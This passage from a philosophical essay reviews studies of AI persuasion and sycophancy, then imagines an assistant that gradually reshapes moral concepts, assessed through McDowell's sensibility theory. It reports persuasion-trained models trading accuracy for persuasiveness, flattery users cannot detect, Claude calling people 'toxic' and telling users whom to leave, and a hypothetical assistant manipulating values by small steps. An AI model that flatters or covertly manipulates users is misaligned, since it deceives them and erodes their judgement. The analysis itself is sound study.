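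The largest experiments concern politics, where the content of the messages seems to matter more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by as much as 27 per cent. Both methods worked by getting the models to use more information, and where they increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

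Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well AI and skilled humans persuaded 6,923 people in four experiments, three of them on British policy questions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than champion debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than the debaters. They think its advantage comes from making more checkable claims per conversation, about 37 on average compared with 12 for the restricted version.

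The number of claims the AI made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so people may have been responding partly to how much the AI had to say. Someone who changes her mind because she has learned thirty relevant facts has changed it for reasons, but these people may not have considered each claim. Even if they did, many of the claims may have been false.

AI can also correct people by giving them information. *Brief chatbot interactions* cites work by Thomas Costello and colleagues in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

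### What people notice

The Hong Kong researchers conclude that their participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that participants rated the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak support, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a conclusion and still like it just as much. The participants may also have known that they had changed their minds, but the researchers did not ask them.

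Cheng and colleagues have better evidence on a narrower question, whether people notice when an AI is flattering them. Participants often described the flattering AI as objective, fair or honest, and they described the critical version this way about as often. So people apparently couldn't tell from a single conversation that the AI was set to take a particular side before they said anything. Flattery also had a stronger effect on those who saw the AI as more objective.

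People did no better at noticing false statements. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers barely correlated with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

*Who's in Charge?* looks at ordinary chatbot use, whereas experiments test chatbots that someone has set up to influence people. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and at two other institutions ran automated classifiers on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to find, among other things, users who handed moral judgements over to the AI. Severe cases were rare, occurring in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. But if a chatbot has a hundred million conversations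 a day, as the researchers suppose, even the lower rate means ten thousand severe cases daily.

In the moderate and severe cases, nearly all users asked for a verdict, such as whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The AI called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users whom to leave. Users seldom objected, but this is hard to interpret. Someone who already thought her boyfriend was selfish has no reason to object when Claude agrees, and the transcripts don't show what she would have thought without Claude.

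The researchers also looked for cases where a user's value judgements had actually become distorted, and found none in that week's conversations. They point out that their rubric, which requires explicit signs from the user, would miss people who notice only years later, or who notice and never tell the AI. The result is therefore compatible with either no distortion or a good deal of distortion that nobody complained about.

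### Approving of the adviser

The evidence suggests that people prefer AI that flatters them, so those who don't notice its influence are unlikely to avoid it out of dislike. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than critical ones. In the live chat, they also trusted the flattering AI more, both as a capable adviser and as a moral one, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. This preference is unsurprising and would probably hold for human advisers too, but it means that the people whom flattery has made more stubborn are also the most likely to seek more of it.

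Claude's users showed a similar preference. When they rated conversations in which they seemed to be handing their moral judgements over to Claude, they gave a higher share of thumbs-ups, as opposed to thumbs-downs, than usual. The people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Still, if users found this kind of advice objectionable, we would expect the ratings to show it.

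Among these rated conversations, the researchers found some in which a user's values seemed to have been distorted, and those were rated well below average. This suggests that people object once they recognise what has happened, but the evidence is partly circular. The researchers identified such cases by signs that included regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly. Conversations in which users came to hold false beliefs about the world were rated above average, and most of those users kept those beliefs.

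Approval also matters because AI companies have used human ratings to train their models, so an assistant could come to weaken its users' indignation without anyone planning it. A user who complains about a neighbour's neglected father may feel better after a soothing reply than after one that asks whether she could visit him, and so rate the soothing reply higher. To see whether training would favour such replies, the researchers tested a model that scores possible answers during Claude's training. On 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an AI into taking over the user's judgement, the model neither favoured nor discouraged answers that did so. That is better than favouring whatever users rate highly, but it would not correct the problem.

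### Does it help to know?

One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments tested the simplest kind of disclosure, telling people that a reply came from an AI. All 801 participants read replies written by an AI, but half believed another person had written them. Those who knew the reply came from an AI rated its quality 0.6 points lower and its moral trustworthiness about one point lower. Yet flattery affected their view of the quarrel, and their willingness to apologise, about as much as it affected the others.

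Two other studies also found that distrust gives little protection against an AI's influence. In the experiment by Landes and colleagues, people trusted human advisers more but followed the AI's advice just as much. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports on 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

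People who see only an "AI" label know much less than Williams's test requires, though. Someone in the live chat would have to learn that the AI had instructions to approve of whatever she had done, which is a much better reason for doubt than learning that it was a machine. *Brief chatbot interactions* mentions an experiment that comes closer to this, in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias. But people warned in advance know only that they may be influenced, whereas Williams has in mind someone who looks back at a belief she already holds and sees what produced it.

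At the end of their live-chat study, Cheng and colleagues told all participants which version of the AI they had talked to, and that its opinion was not a real judgement of their conduct. The participants had already given their ratings, so the results don't show whether anyone changed their mind again after learning this. Researchers could easily run a small version of Williams's test by repeating the same questions after this explanation.

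### How long the changes last

Three of the research teams went back to their participants later.

| Study | Who and when | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brief chatbot interactions*, towards leniency | 47 people, about two weeks | 0.5 points lower out of 9 | 0.7 points lower |
| *Brief chatbot interactions*, towards strictness | 26 people, about two weeks | 1.3 points higher out of 9 | 1.5 points higher |
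| Lyu and colleagues, gap in deontological inclination | 124 people, two weeks | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 |
| Lyu and colleagues, gap in utilitarian inclination | 124 people, two weeks | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political attitudes | 2,782 people, five to ten months | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points |

The effect in the Hong Kong study seems to have lasted for two weeks without growing, although the researchers say it grew stronger. The difference between the two later measurements was not statistically significant. Ratings of the acts people had discussed only with the neutral chatbot also fell by 0.2 points. If we subtract that fall, the shift towards leniency was just under half a point at both measurements.

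Most of the AI's effect on political attitudes disappeared over time. After a typical gap of ten months, a small effect was still detectable, but the human persuaders' effect was not. In a fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI raise money for charity, and it did much better than professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

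Political attitudes may fade at a different rate from moral ones, and no one has followed the moral changes for longer than two weeks. Fading also doesn't show that people criticised what the AI had told them, since they may have forgotten it or heard the opposite from someone else. Most of these effects also come from a single session, and the political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. People who use an assistant every day might hear the same view again before the effect of the last conversation has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether repeated conversations sustain or add to these effects.

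### A changed answer and a changed sensibility

All these experiments record what people say about a case or a policy, or what they would do. One changed answer is not enough to show that a sensibility has changed because, in Wiggins's terms, a person's opinion can change while her susceptibility stays the same. If an AI persuades a woman that she was right to shout at her brother, she may still be just as ready to feel ashamed the next time she shouts at somebody.

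To show that a sensibility had changed, researchers would need to find people responding differently to cases that the AI had never discussed with them. Lyu and colleagues come closest. Their measure draws on 20 dilemmas rather than one, which makes it less likely that people had merely changed their minds about a particular case. But the participants had discussed those same 20 dilemmas with the chatbot, so two weeks later they may just have remembered its arguments. A second experiment found that the chatbots' influence also affected how people judged disputed social policies. This is some evidence of a wider change, but people can apply a principle they have recently heard to a new question without feeling differently about anything.

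In the Hong Kong experiment, when the chatbot argued for leniency, people rated the acts as less immoral but did not significantly change how much punishment they wanted. Someone who really came to see the manager's favouritism as less serious would probably want a milder punishment. The researchers point out that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, and that judging an act and wanting to punish it may be separate responses. Even so, the change seems narrower than the word "values" in the paper's title suggests.

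None of these studies measured whether people had become less able to feel indignation, or less likely to notice that someone needed help. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies seldom mention the other person, which suggests how an assistant might cause such a loss. A user who discusses every quarrel with an AI that leaves out the other person's side may gradually stop asking about it herself. But this is a guess about years of use, and the evidence comes from single conversations.

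We also can't estimate the effect over a generation by multiplying these effects. The participants were adults who had acquired their moral responses before they used the chatbot, and most of what they heard from other people afterwards had nothing to do with the experiment. A participant who came away too pleased with herself could go home to a sister who told her she had behaved badly. By 2050, the sister might have been using the same assistant for twenty years, and she may be less likely to object because her own judgement has shifted too.

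## What if the AI also reshapes the standards used for criticism?

In the running example so far, the assistant has left intact responses and concepts that its critics can appeal to. The woman who is calm about the abandoned father still minds about a thirsty dog, and she still calls other people callous. A more thorough assistant could change these responses and concepts too, so that appealing to them no longer counted against the daughter.

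### Partial, stepwise and total change

The assistant might make a partial, stepwise or total change. In the partial change, it alters only the response to abandonment, so that people stop feeling indignant when someone abandons a frail parent but otherwise think as they did in 2030. In the stepwise change, it also alters the concepts linked to that response, such as gratitude, duty and cruelty, one at a time between 2030 and 2050. In the total change, it changes nothing until 2050 and then replaces the whole moral outlook within a week.

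Two of McDowell's critics, Frauke Kurbacher and Stefan Heßbrüggen-Walter, distinguish two ways of criticising a judgement. We can ask whether it meets the standards we already have, as when someone wonders whether the thing in a dark corner really is a chair. We can also question the standards themselves, as a traveller might wonder whether the concept of a chair is useful in the country she is visiting. The two critics imagine a traditional society that lets people question whether things are as they believe, but refuses to change its concepts. They think McDowell would not call such a society rational. In his reply in *Reason and Nature*, McDowell accepts the distinction and says reflection has to cover both kinds of question.

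After the partial change, people can make both kinds of criticism with concepts the assistant hasn't changed. After the stepwise change, the daughter meets the standards of 2050, because by then nobody counts what she did as neglect. People can still question those standards, but only by relying on other standards the assistant has also changed.

The total change is the most thorough but probably also the easiest to notice. A woman who opened her diary a week later would find pages of worry about her father that she could hardly understand. She would find the same puzzling worry in films, wills and court judgments. Unless the assistant also rewrote the records and people's memories, many people would ask what had happened that week. During the stepwise change, by contrast, each year's diary would look much like the previous year's.

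McDowell doubts that the two outlooks could differ so much that neither population could understand the other. Following the philosopher Donald Davidson, he holds that if something counts as another outlook at all, the two sides must in principle be able to understand each other, though a refusal to listen may prevent this in practice. So the adults of 2050 could learn to understand the diaries. They might still disagree with the diarists, and understanding the diaries would not settle whether both groups meant the same thing by "right".

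### Ten linked concepts

The assistant might first suggest to its users that we owe gratitude only for favours we asked for, which sounds reasonable if we think of unwanted presents. Nobody asks to be fed as a baby, so the father loses his claim to gratitude. Some months later, the assistant suggests that a special duty to help someone must rest on a promise or a debt of gratitude. The daughter made no promise and now owes no gratitude, so by these standards she has no special duty to help her father. The assistant doesn't need to change the definition of neglect, because the daughter isn't neglecting her father if she doesn't owe him care.

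An invented model shows how far such a process can go. It has ten concepts: gratitude, duty, cruelty, neglect, callousness, loyalty, kindness, respect, fairness and shame. Each has a setting from 0 to 10 for how much weight people put on a helpless parent's need when applying the concept. At 10, the need nearly always decides the matter, and at 0 it makes no difference. In 2030, all ten concepts are at 10. People accept a changed concept if its new setting is within one point of the average of the other nine. This rule represents coherence, since a concept far out of line with the rest will seem wrong to people.

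The assistant first lowers gratitude to 9. The other nine concepts average 10, so the gap is one point and people accept the change. It then lowers duty to 9, and the gap is slightly smaller because gratitude is already at 9. When all ten concepts are at 9, it goes back to gratitude and lowers it to 8. After ten rounds, or a hundred changes, every concept is at 0. Spread over twenty years, that is about one change every ten weeks.

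| Change | New setting | Average of the other nine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st: gratitude, from 10 to 9 | 9 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| 2nd: duty, from 10 to 9 | 9 | 9.89 | 0.89 |
| 10th: shame, from 10 to 9 | 9 | 9.00 | 0.00 |
| 51st: gratitude, from 5 to 4 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 100th: shame, from 1 to 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gratitude as it is in 2050, proposed in 2030 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The gap between a newly changed concept and the average of the other nine never exceeds one point. If a round lowers the settings from *n* to *n* − 1, and *k* concepts have already moved, the other nine average *n* − *k*/9, so the gap is 1 − *k*/9. The concepts not yet changed in that round also stay within a point of the rest. Yet people in 2030 would have rejected every final concept, because each would have been ten points out of line with the other nine they had.

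A coherence test fails here because it compares people's concepts only with one another. The outlook of 2050 has no gaps between its concepts, so it passes as easily as the outlook of 2030. We can't simply forbid long series of small changes, because the same hundred changes in reverse would turn an indifferent society into a caring one, with gaps of exactly the same size. Some real moral progress may have happened this way, as people altered one concept after another until slavery no longer made sense to them. Requiring every concept to stay within a point of where it stood in 2030 wouldn't help much either. It would stop the assistant at 9, but only by tying the standard to a date again.

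The philosopher Christoph Jedan worried that McDowell's picture of piecemeal repair, in which we revise some of our views while relying on others, is a form of coherentism that leads to relativism. McDowell agrees that coherence is an important criterion but doesn't think damaging relativism follows. If coherence were the only criterion, the model would prove Jedan right. For McDowell, though, people who repair an outlook are also trying to get something right about their subject, in this case what a helpless father's need calls for.

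### Does the model defeat a test of merit?

The settings record how much weight people give to the father's need. None of the hundred changes makes him any less cold or hungry, so none alters what his need merits. *Response Dependence* makes the same point about slavery, which always merited outrage, whatever most people once felt.

Suppose the father's need merits a weight of 8, because people in 2030 expected somewhat too much of daughters. Then the first twenty changes improve the outlook and the other eighty make it worse. The gaps follow the same pattern in every round, so a person checking for coherence would not notice when the changes stopped being improvements.

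Nobody can calculate the 8, however. People have to judge what the need merits, and they can only do so with the concepts they have. After the sixtieth change, all ten concepts are at 4. If people then ask how much a helpless father's need should count, they will probably say about as much as they already think it does. Merit is therefore still the standard after the hundred changes, but people may gradually lose the ability to apply it correctly.

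### Defective and detectably defective

If all the tape measures in a town shrank at the same rate, they would all be wrong, but nobody would find out by comparing one with another. Someone might discover the error from an old building plan or a visitor's tape measure, but without either, it might last forever.

McDowell recognises this sort of possibility in a passage of *Mind and World* that Kurbacher and Heßbrüggen-Walter quote. He says that a way of thinking may pass its own examination and still be unacceptable, because its standards for self-scrutiny may have defects that nobody has noticed yet, "such as parochialism or reliance on bad prejudice". He doesn't say that there could be defects which the people concerned could *never* notice, but he thinks a correct view may be out of reach for people in some cultural positions, which comes close to saying this.

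How easily people could detect the defect depends on how they came to have it. After the partial change, a thoughtful person could find it on her own by comparing the father with the dog. During the stepwise change, someone old enough might remember that "duty" used to cover more, and later people could compare their concepts with those in old books or in a community that never used the assistant. After a total change that included records and memories, people might have no way to detect it.

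Two other critics, Johannes Kipf and Frank Köhler, asked McDowell how people who experience moral demands as commands could ever come to doubt them. He compared such a person to a mathematician who at first finds a supposed proof compelling, then sees on reflection that it isn't. An adult of 2050 might similarly ask whether it is really so obvious that the daughter was free to go. But the mathematician finds the flaw because she can still tell when one step follows from another. If someone had tampered with that ability, she could find the proof compelling every time she checked it.

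Even after a total change, a critic can still describe the father's situation in words such as "cold", "frightened" and "alone". McDowell says that people who see a situation differently in moral terms still face the same situation as we can describe it before raising any ethical question. A critic can start from that description, but the adults of 2050 already accept it. An adult who grows old and waits alone in her own flat will know exactly how miserable it is. But with all her concepts at 0, she may think of this as bad luck, and it won't occur to her that her son has wronged her.

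Sensibility theory can allow for a defect that no one could detect, even though it ties values to human responses. The tie is only that we can't understand callousness apart from the response it merits. People in 2030 can have that response, so they can understand what their successors would be missing. If no human being could ever respond to a supposed value, the theory would give us no way to understand what that value was.

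### The two standpoints

People with the 2030 outlook think the daughter left a helpless man to suffer when she could easily have got him help, and that anyone who sees nothing wrong with this has lost something important. People with the 2050 outlook think people in 2030 were sentimental, tied daughters to old men by guilt, called this love and mistook a painful habit for insight. Each group can also explain why the other disagrees: people in 2030 can point to the assistant, and people in 2050 to the centuries in which families needed free nursing and brought up girls to provide it.

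Kipf and Köhler raise a similar problem for McDowell. A widow in India wants to be burned with her dead husband, and a British officer wants to prevent it. Each wants what their own values require. If both see the situation correctly, there seem to be two contradictory facts. If at most one does, Kipf and Köhler think there should be criteria for deciding which, and that both should be able to reach the right view.

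McDowell replies that facts can't contradict each other, so at most one of the conflicting views is right. He sees no reason to accept either of Kipf and Köhler's demands. Someone who meets disagreement has no criterion to apply. She can only re-examine her own view, and she may then change her mind, become unsure or stay confident.

On this view, sensibility theory does not rank the 2030 outlook above the 2050 outlook, but it does rule out saying that both are right about the same act in the same circumstances. We are entitled to prefer the 2030 verdict if we have thought hard about the father, his daughter and the best case for her leaving, and still find that his need called for more than he got. That entitlement comes from what we can say about him, and it would be no stronger if we had lived earlier or if more people agreed with us.

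People in 2050 can say that they have thought hard too. McDowell expects complaints of this kind. He says that if we ranked senses of humour from within our own, we could expect to be accused of fraud on behalf of the people whose humour we called blunt. Such a complaint is sometimes justified, but both sides can make it without being equally well placed, just as two people may each claim to have checked a sum when only one has done it correctly.

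Two people who disagree about a sum can settle it by a method they both accept. After the partial change, people in 2030 and 2050 would still share enough concepts to argue, and the later population might lose the argument by its own standards. After the stepwise or total change, they might share very little. We could then be justified in preferring the 2030 verdict and still have nothing to say that would persuade anyone in 2050. McDowell points out that finding a custom abhorrent doesn't by itself oblige us to prevent it. If a few people in 2050 had kept the older outlook, being right about the father would not by itself entitle them to use an assistant to change everybody back.

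### When people can't tell reasons from manipulation

Both verdicts assume that people in 2050 still make moral claims that could be true. McDowell's response to MacIntyre suggests that they may no longer be making such claims, because the assistant might also have destroyed their grasp of the difference between giving reasons and manipulating.

In a hypothetical 2050, people speak of being "brought round" by an AI assistant. A woman who feels uneasy about her father asks the assistant to bring her round, which it may do with a statistic, a tune or softer kitchen lighting. It never occurs to her to ask whether the statistic was a better reason than the tune.

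This leads to a different verdict on the change:

1. People can arrive at moral truths, in a serious sense, only if their way of thinking distinguishes reasons from manipulation.
2. The assistant has left people without the means to draw this distinction.
3. So nothing they say in moral terms, with the concepts they now have, can count as true in that sense. This includes the claim that it is right to abandon a frail parent.
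4. The assistant has therefore not made abandonment right. It has left people unable to say anything true about whether it is.

Only the first step is McDowell's, and he applies it to MacIntyre's claim about modern moral language, not to a future population. Extending it is attractive because the conclusion doesn't depend on any view about what children owe their parents. Someone who thinks the daughter was entitled to leave could also accept the conclusion. They would have their own reason to regret the change, since people in 2050 could no longer agree with them in any serious sense.

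The father is still owed the same things in 2050, even though the loss affects what people can say then. People in 2030 who still distinguish reasons from manipulation may say, truly, that it would be wrong to abandon him in 2050. The loss also need not be permanent. McDowell writes that if MacIntyre is right, McDowell's own contemporaries would have to reform their concepts to earn the notion of truth. He warns that people's moral concepts may be "too sparse and crude" for moral thinking to count as an exercise of reason, and says we can rule this out only by examining the concepts we still have. A society with law courts and laboratories must still tell evidence from trickery somewhere, and people might be able to bring that distinction back into their moral thinking.

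But an assistant could do a lot of damage without touching the distinction, because manipulation is not one of the ten concepts in the model. After all hundred changes, people might be quick to spot a dishonest salesman yet give no weight to a father's need. Their moral claims could still be true or false, so we would still have to explain the conflicting verdicts of 2030 and 2050. MacIntyre may also be right about people today. In that case, the people of 2030 have no serious claim to moral truth either, and the assistant can't take it from them.

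### The charge of complacency

People who believe that their outlook lets them see what others miss may use that belief as an excuse not to listen. Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* (1998) turns this into an objection to McDowell. Ross and Turner defend McDowell against it in *Sensibility Theory and Conservative Complacency* (2005), although they broadly agree with Blackburn about the nature of moral judgement.

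Blackburn divides moral judgement into inputs and outputs. An input is a way someone takes the world to be, such as believing that a new boy at a boarding school is shy and easily frightened. An output is an attitude for or against something, such as disapproving of teasing him. If we keep the two apart, we can ask whether the facts about the boy deserve this response. On McDowell's view, we can't always keep them apart. A person who sees that it is cruel to tease the boy is both describing the situation and moved to stop it. Philosophers sometimes call this single state of mind a "besire", because it is part belief and part desire.

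The school bully sees nothing cruel in the teasing, which seems to him what the boy deserves. If moral judgement is a kind of seeing, he can dismiss his critics as blind to something he sees. Blackburn concludes that McDowell's theory supports a "conservative and ultimately self-serving complacency". He accepts that criticism might still change the bully's mind, but argues that the theory gives the bully a reason to stand firm. It might also give the adults of 2050 a reason to stand firm against our criticism, and give us one when they call us sentimental.

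Ross and Turner reply that the bully probably shares our sensibility. He thinks it is wrong to tease shy people, but other attitudes override this one when he meets this boy, and a good talking-to may be enough. If he lacks the response, we can try to teach it to him, because moral sensibilities are largely products of culture. Blackburn has to rely on the same remedy. In his account, general goals, such as wanting people not to suffer, link a person's beliefs about the boy to their attitude towards teasing him. People acquire these goals from their culture too, so neither theory offers a better way to change the bully.

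Blackburn could answer that the bully still has his excuse, because he believes he sees a genuine feature of the world. Ross and Turner think this assumes Blackburn's own idea of a genuine feature, which is one that would appear in a value-free description of the world. Someone who had detected such a feature might be justified in ignoring critics. McDowell thinks there is no such description, and that training can open people to features they had missed, as it can teach them to hear jazz as more than noise. Someone who believes this has reason to suspect that she may be missing something herself.

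Ross and Turner also discuss a subtler way for the daughter to avoid criticism. She might say that general remarks about abandoned parents don't apply to her father, since McDowell doesn't believe that any set of rules could settle moral questions. Ross and Turner answer that McDowell accepts general moral truths and denies only that these truths provide a method for reaching verdicts. Her critics can therefore appeal to such truths, and she has to explain what makes her father an exception.

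These replies are convincing about the bully, who lives among people who could teach him better, but less so when everyone uses the same assistant. Ross and Turner write that characterizations of reality are "as malleable as the sensibilities that tune into reality", and the assistant has exploited this malleability. They say the training they have in mind includes giving reasons and pointing to examples, so they aren't defending every way of changing people's sensibilities. But their defence works only where people can still tell such training from manipulation.

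However, Blackburn's theory offers no better protection. The assistant may have changed people's general goals as well as their particular reactions. They can still separate inputs from outputs and ask whether a man's cold and hunger deserve a response, but they will answer with the goals the assistant gave them. Blackburn's objection is still a useful warning to anyone who relies on McDowell. If we tell the adults of 2050 that they can't see what is wrong, we also have to say what they are missing.

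### Does morality need outside support?

*Toward fin de siècle ethics* (Darwall, Gibbard and Railton 1992), a survey of twentieth-century moral theory, raises two objections to sensibility theories. A defender can answer both by arguing that they give too little weight to the autonomy of morality, the idea that moral questions need moral answers and that morality needs no outside justification. H. A. Prichard and P. F. Strawson each defended a form of this idea without relying on sensibility theory, so their arguments give the theory's defenders independent support.

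Someone in 2050 might know that people used to call it a duty to look after one's father, and ask why she should look after hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Harold Arthur Prichard* describes Prichard as the leader of a group of Oxford moral philosophers between the wars. He thought philosophers were wrong to look for an answer to this kind of question. His 1912 essay "Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?" argues that showing someone that an act is in her interest may make her want to do it, but doesn't show that she ought to. If she doubts whether she has a duty, he thought, she has to go back to the situation that is supposed to create it, or imagine it as vividly as she can, and think about it morally.

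If Prichard is right, the lack of a proof from outside morality does not count against the verdict of 2030. But his remedy for doubt is little help to someone whose capacity for moral thought has changed. After the stepwise change, a woman could imagine the cold flat in every detail, think about it as well as she could, and still conclude that nothing was wrong.

Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) concerns feelings such as resentment, gratitude and indignation. If a man treads on your hand, you may resent it until you learn that he stumbled. You then correct your response by standards that belong to the practice of holding people responsible. Some philosophers think the whole practice would be unjustified if earlier events determined everything we do. Strawson replied that the practice as a whole neither needs nor can have a justification from outside, since it comes with human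 society and we can't seriously imagine giving it up.

An assistant that made a total change would show that people *can* lose such feelings. Strawson could still say that losing them is different from discovering that they were unjustified, just as losing your hearing is different from discovering that there was never any music. But he would have to rely less on the claim that we can't give them up. His strategy is also controversial in the debate it was meant for. In *Minimal Optimism*, Emilsson (2024) examines three defenses of the idea that the truth of determinism doesn't matter for responsibility and finds none of them adequate.

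### Has someone already done this to us?

An adult of 2050 could answer all this criticism by asking where the outlook of 2030 came from. Priests, governments, novelists and relatives shaped it, and some of them had an interest in cheap care for the old. Perhaps our outlook, too, is the result of a hundred small changes.

McDowell's remark that people's standards for self-scrutiny may have unnoticed defects applies to us as much as to the adults of 2050, and we can't rule out such defects by inspecting our whole outlook from outside. But the bare possibility that we are wrong somewhere doesn't tell us what to correct. It also can't be a reason to suspend all our moral standards at once, because it troubles us only because we think manipulation can discredit an outlook, and we would have to suspend that standard too. This reply shows that a general suspicion isn't enough to overturn our outlook,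 but it doesn't show that our outlook is sound, since the adults of 2050 could say the same in their own defence.

Specific evidence, however, can count against part of an outlook. Suppose historians found that people in 2030 were indignant at daughters who left their fathers but readily forgave sons who did the same, and traced this pattern to a time when families kept a girl at home to save the cost of a nurse. We would then have good reason to distrust that part of our outlook, and we would know how to correct it, because the father is just as cold whichever child has left. We should expect more of sons, or find ways to look after old people that don't take over one person's life, but we would have no reason to care less about whether anyone comes.

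## Does the view keep rightness steady without fixing a date?

If people in 2030 blamed daughters who left their fathers and readily forgave sons who did the same, their outlook needed correcting. An account of rightness should allow for that correction without implying that the assistant could make abandonment right by making people indifferent to it. Dispositional accounts have trouble doing both, because they have to appeal either to responses the assistant can change or to responses nobody can correct.

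### Three accounts of one act

The simple dispositional account is flexible because its verdicts follow what most adults feel at the time of the act. The table compares it with an account rigidified to 2030 and with the no-priority view.

| | Flexible account | Account rigidified to 2030 | No-priority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is abandonment wrong in 2050? | No | Yes | Yes, if the father's situation merits indignation |
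| Can moral improvement after 2030 count? | No. Responses change, but later ones can't be more accurate than earlier ones | Only if it brings people closer to the responses of 2030 | Yes, if the later responses fit their objects better |
| What if the responses of 2030 were already corrupt? | They settled what was wrong until people's responses changed | They settle what is wrong for good | People in 2030 were mistaken, and later people may find this out |

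Imagine a neighbouring country that has never had the assistant. In 2030, nine in ten of its adults feel indignation at a daughter who leaves a helpless father, but only three in ten feel it at a son who does the same. A few reformers argue that the father is just as cold whichever child has left. More than half of adults accept this by 2041, and by 2050 nine in ten feel indignation at either child.

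On the flexible account, the reformers were mistaken when they started and became right in 2041, because until then most people didn't mind what sons did. On this account, any reformer who begins in a minority is mistaken at first, however good her arguments. On the account rigidified to 2030, the reformers never become right, even when nearly everyone agrees with them. On the no-priority view, they were right from the first day if the father's need called for as much from a son as from a daughter.

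Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives an extreme example of a problem for flexible accounts. If some change in the atmosphere led people to approve of torture for fun, a flexible account would imply that such torture was permissible in those circumstances. He still offers these accounts a limited defence. We sometimes judge an agent from her own perspective and sometimes by the facts of the situation, and a flexible account is not clearly implausible for the first kind of judgement. It may be fair to say that a daughter in 2050 did nothing wrong by the standards of everyone she knew, and to blame her less for that reason, but this doesn't tell us whether she should have left him.

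The rigidified account has the opposite fault. In *Instances of Instantiation*, a dissertation on subjective and objective properties, Brynjarsdóttir (2007) imagines a rule she calls "monarchy", under which something is funny if and only if a queen called Emma finds it amusing and judges it funny. Emma cannot be mistaken about what is funny, and anyone who disagrees with her is wrong by definition. An account rigidified to 2030 gives one generation the same position in ethics.

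Its defenders could soften it by using the responses that people in 2030 would have had after learning more and thinking harder. Perhaps many of them would have been indignant at sons too if someone had pointed out the inconsistency. The reformers would then have been right, because they were developing something already present in people. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* observes that philosophers who favour accounts of this kind rarely let all our actual responses count. They owe us a reason for privileging some over others. Vallentyne's examples of ideal conditions include being fully informed, fully rational and benevolent. If the people of 2030 were already callous, more information would not change that, so the account would have to rely on benevolence. But then we have put a moral standard into the account ourselves, and the year 2030 contributes very little. Vallentyne also mentions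 a worry he finds in Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's work, that the more ideal these imagined people are, the less they resemble us, and the less clear it is why their responses should guide us.

### Why merit needs no date

On the no-priority view, we can argue that abandonment has the same moral status in both years without saying whose responses count:

1. Whether the daughter's conduct merits indignation depends on features of what she did. Her father was helpless, she knew that nobody else would come, and a telephone call would have got him help.
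2. The indignation or indifference of the surrounding population is not one of these features.
3. Two acts with the same relevant features merit the same response.
4. The act in 2050 has the same relevant features as the act in 2030.
5. So either both acts merit indignation or neither does.

A dispositional account derives its verdicts from a population's responses. Rigidification makes it always use the same responses. Sensibility theory appeals to merit, which does not depend on anyone's responses at a particular time, so there are no responses to fix.

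The argument extends McDowell's distinction between what a thing elicits and what it merits, and Wiggins's warning that agreement about a value doesn't create it, though neither philosopher framed the matter in terms of dates. It shows what follows from their view but doesn't prove the view, since a defender of the flexible account would reject the second step.

People's feelings can still affect, in the ordinary way, what an act merits. In 2030, a father whose daughter stays away on his birthday may feel snubbed. If nobody marks birthdays in 2050, her staying away no longer hurts him, and there may be nothing to resent. An assistant that ended the custom would have changed which acts are hurtful, but it would have done so by changing the father's circumstances, as a new bus route to his street might change how often his daughter ought to visit. The running example is different because the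 father there is as cold and hungry as before.

### Whose responses are "ours"?

In his reply to López de Sa, McDowell mentions people "as we are", and Wiggins writes about *our* responses. These words might seem to tie rightness to a particular population again, and so to a particular date.

Okuda's *デイヴィッド・ウィギンズ「感受的主観主義？」* identifies where relativity enters Wiggins's account. For a remark to be patronising is for it to make a certain response appropriate, and this is not relative to anyone. Relativity enters when we add that the response is ours. Wiggins sees no need to insist that people who lack this pairing of property and response would respond as we do.

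The objection is that "our" must refer to somebody. If it refers to the people of 2030, the no-priority view is rigidified to 2030 after all. If it refers to whoever is speaking, people in 2050 can use the word too, and what merits a response would seem to change with the speaker.

Patkowski's master's thesis, *Does McDowell's Sensibility Theory Lead to an Unacceptable Relativism?* (2014), develops a similar objection to McDowell. McDowell takes from Wittgenstein the idea that nothing fixed in advance determines how to go on applying a word. People apply words correctly within shared customs and ways of life, and only insiders fully grasp the rules. Patkowski infers that what merits a response depends on dispositions people actually share, some common to the species and others local, so moral truth is relative to local practice. She thinks McDowell can accept this relativism, with some help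 from Williams. It is harder to accept when an AI assistant can change the practice. If merit depends on a community's actual practice, the assistant can change what merits indignation by changing that practice, which brings us back to the flexible account.

### Colour and the human scale

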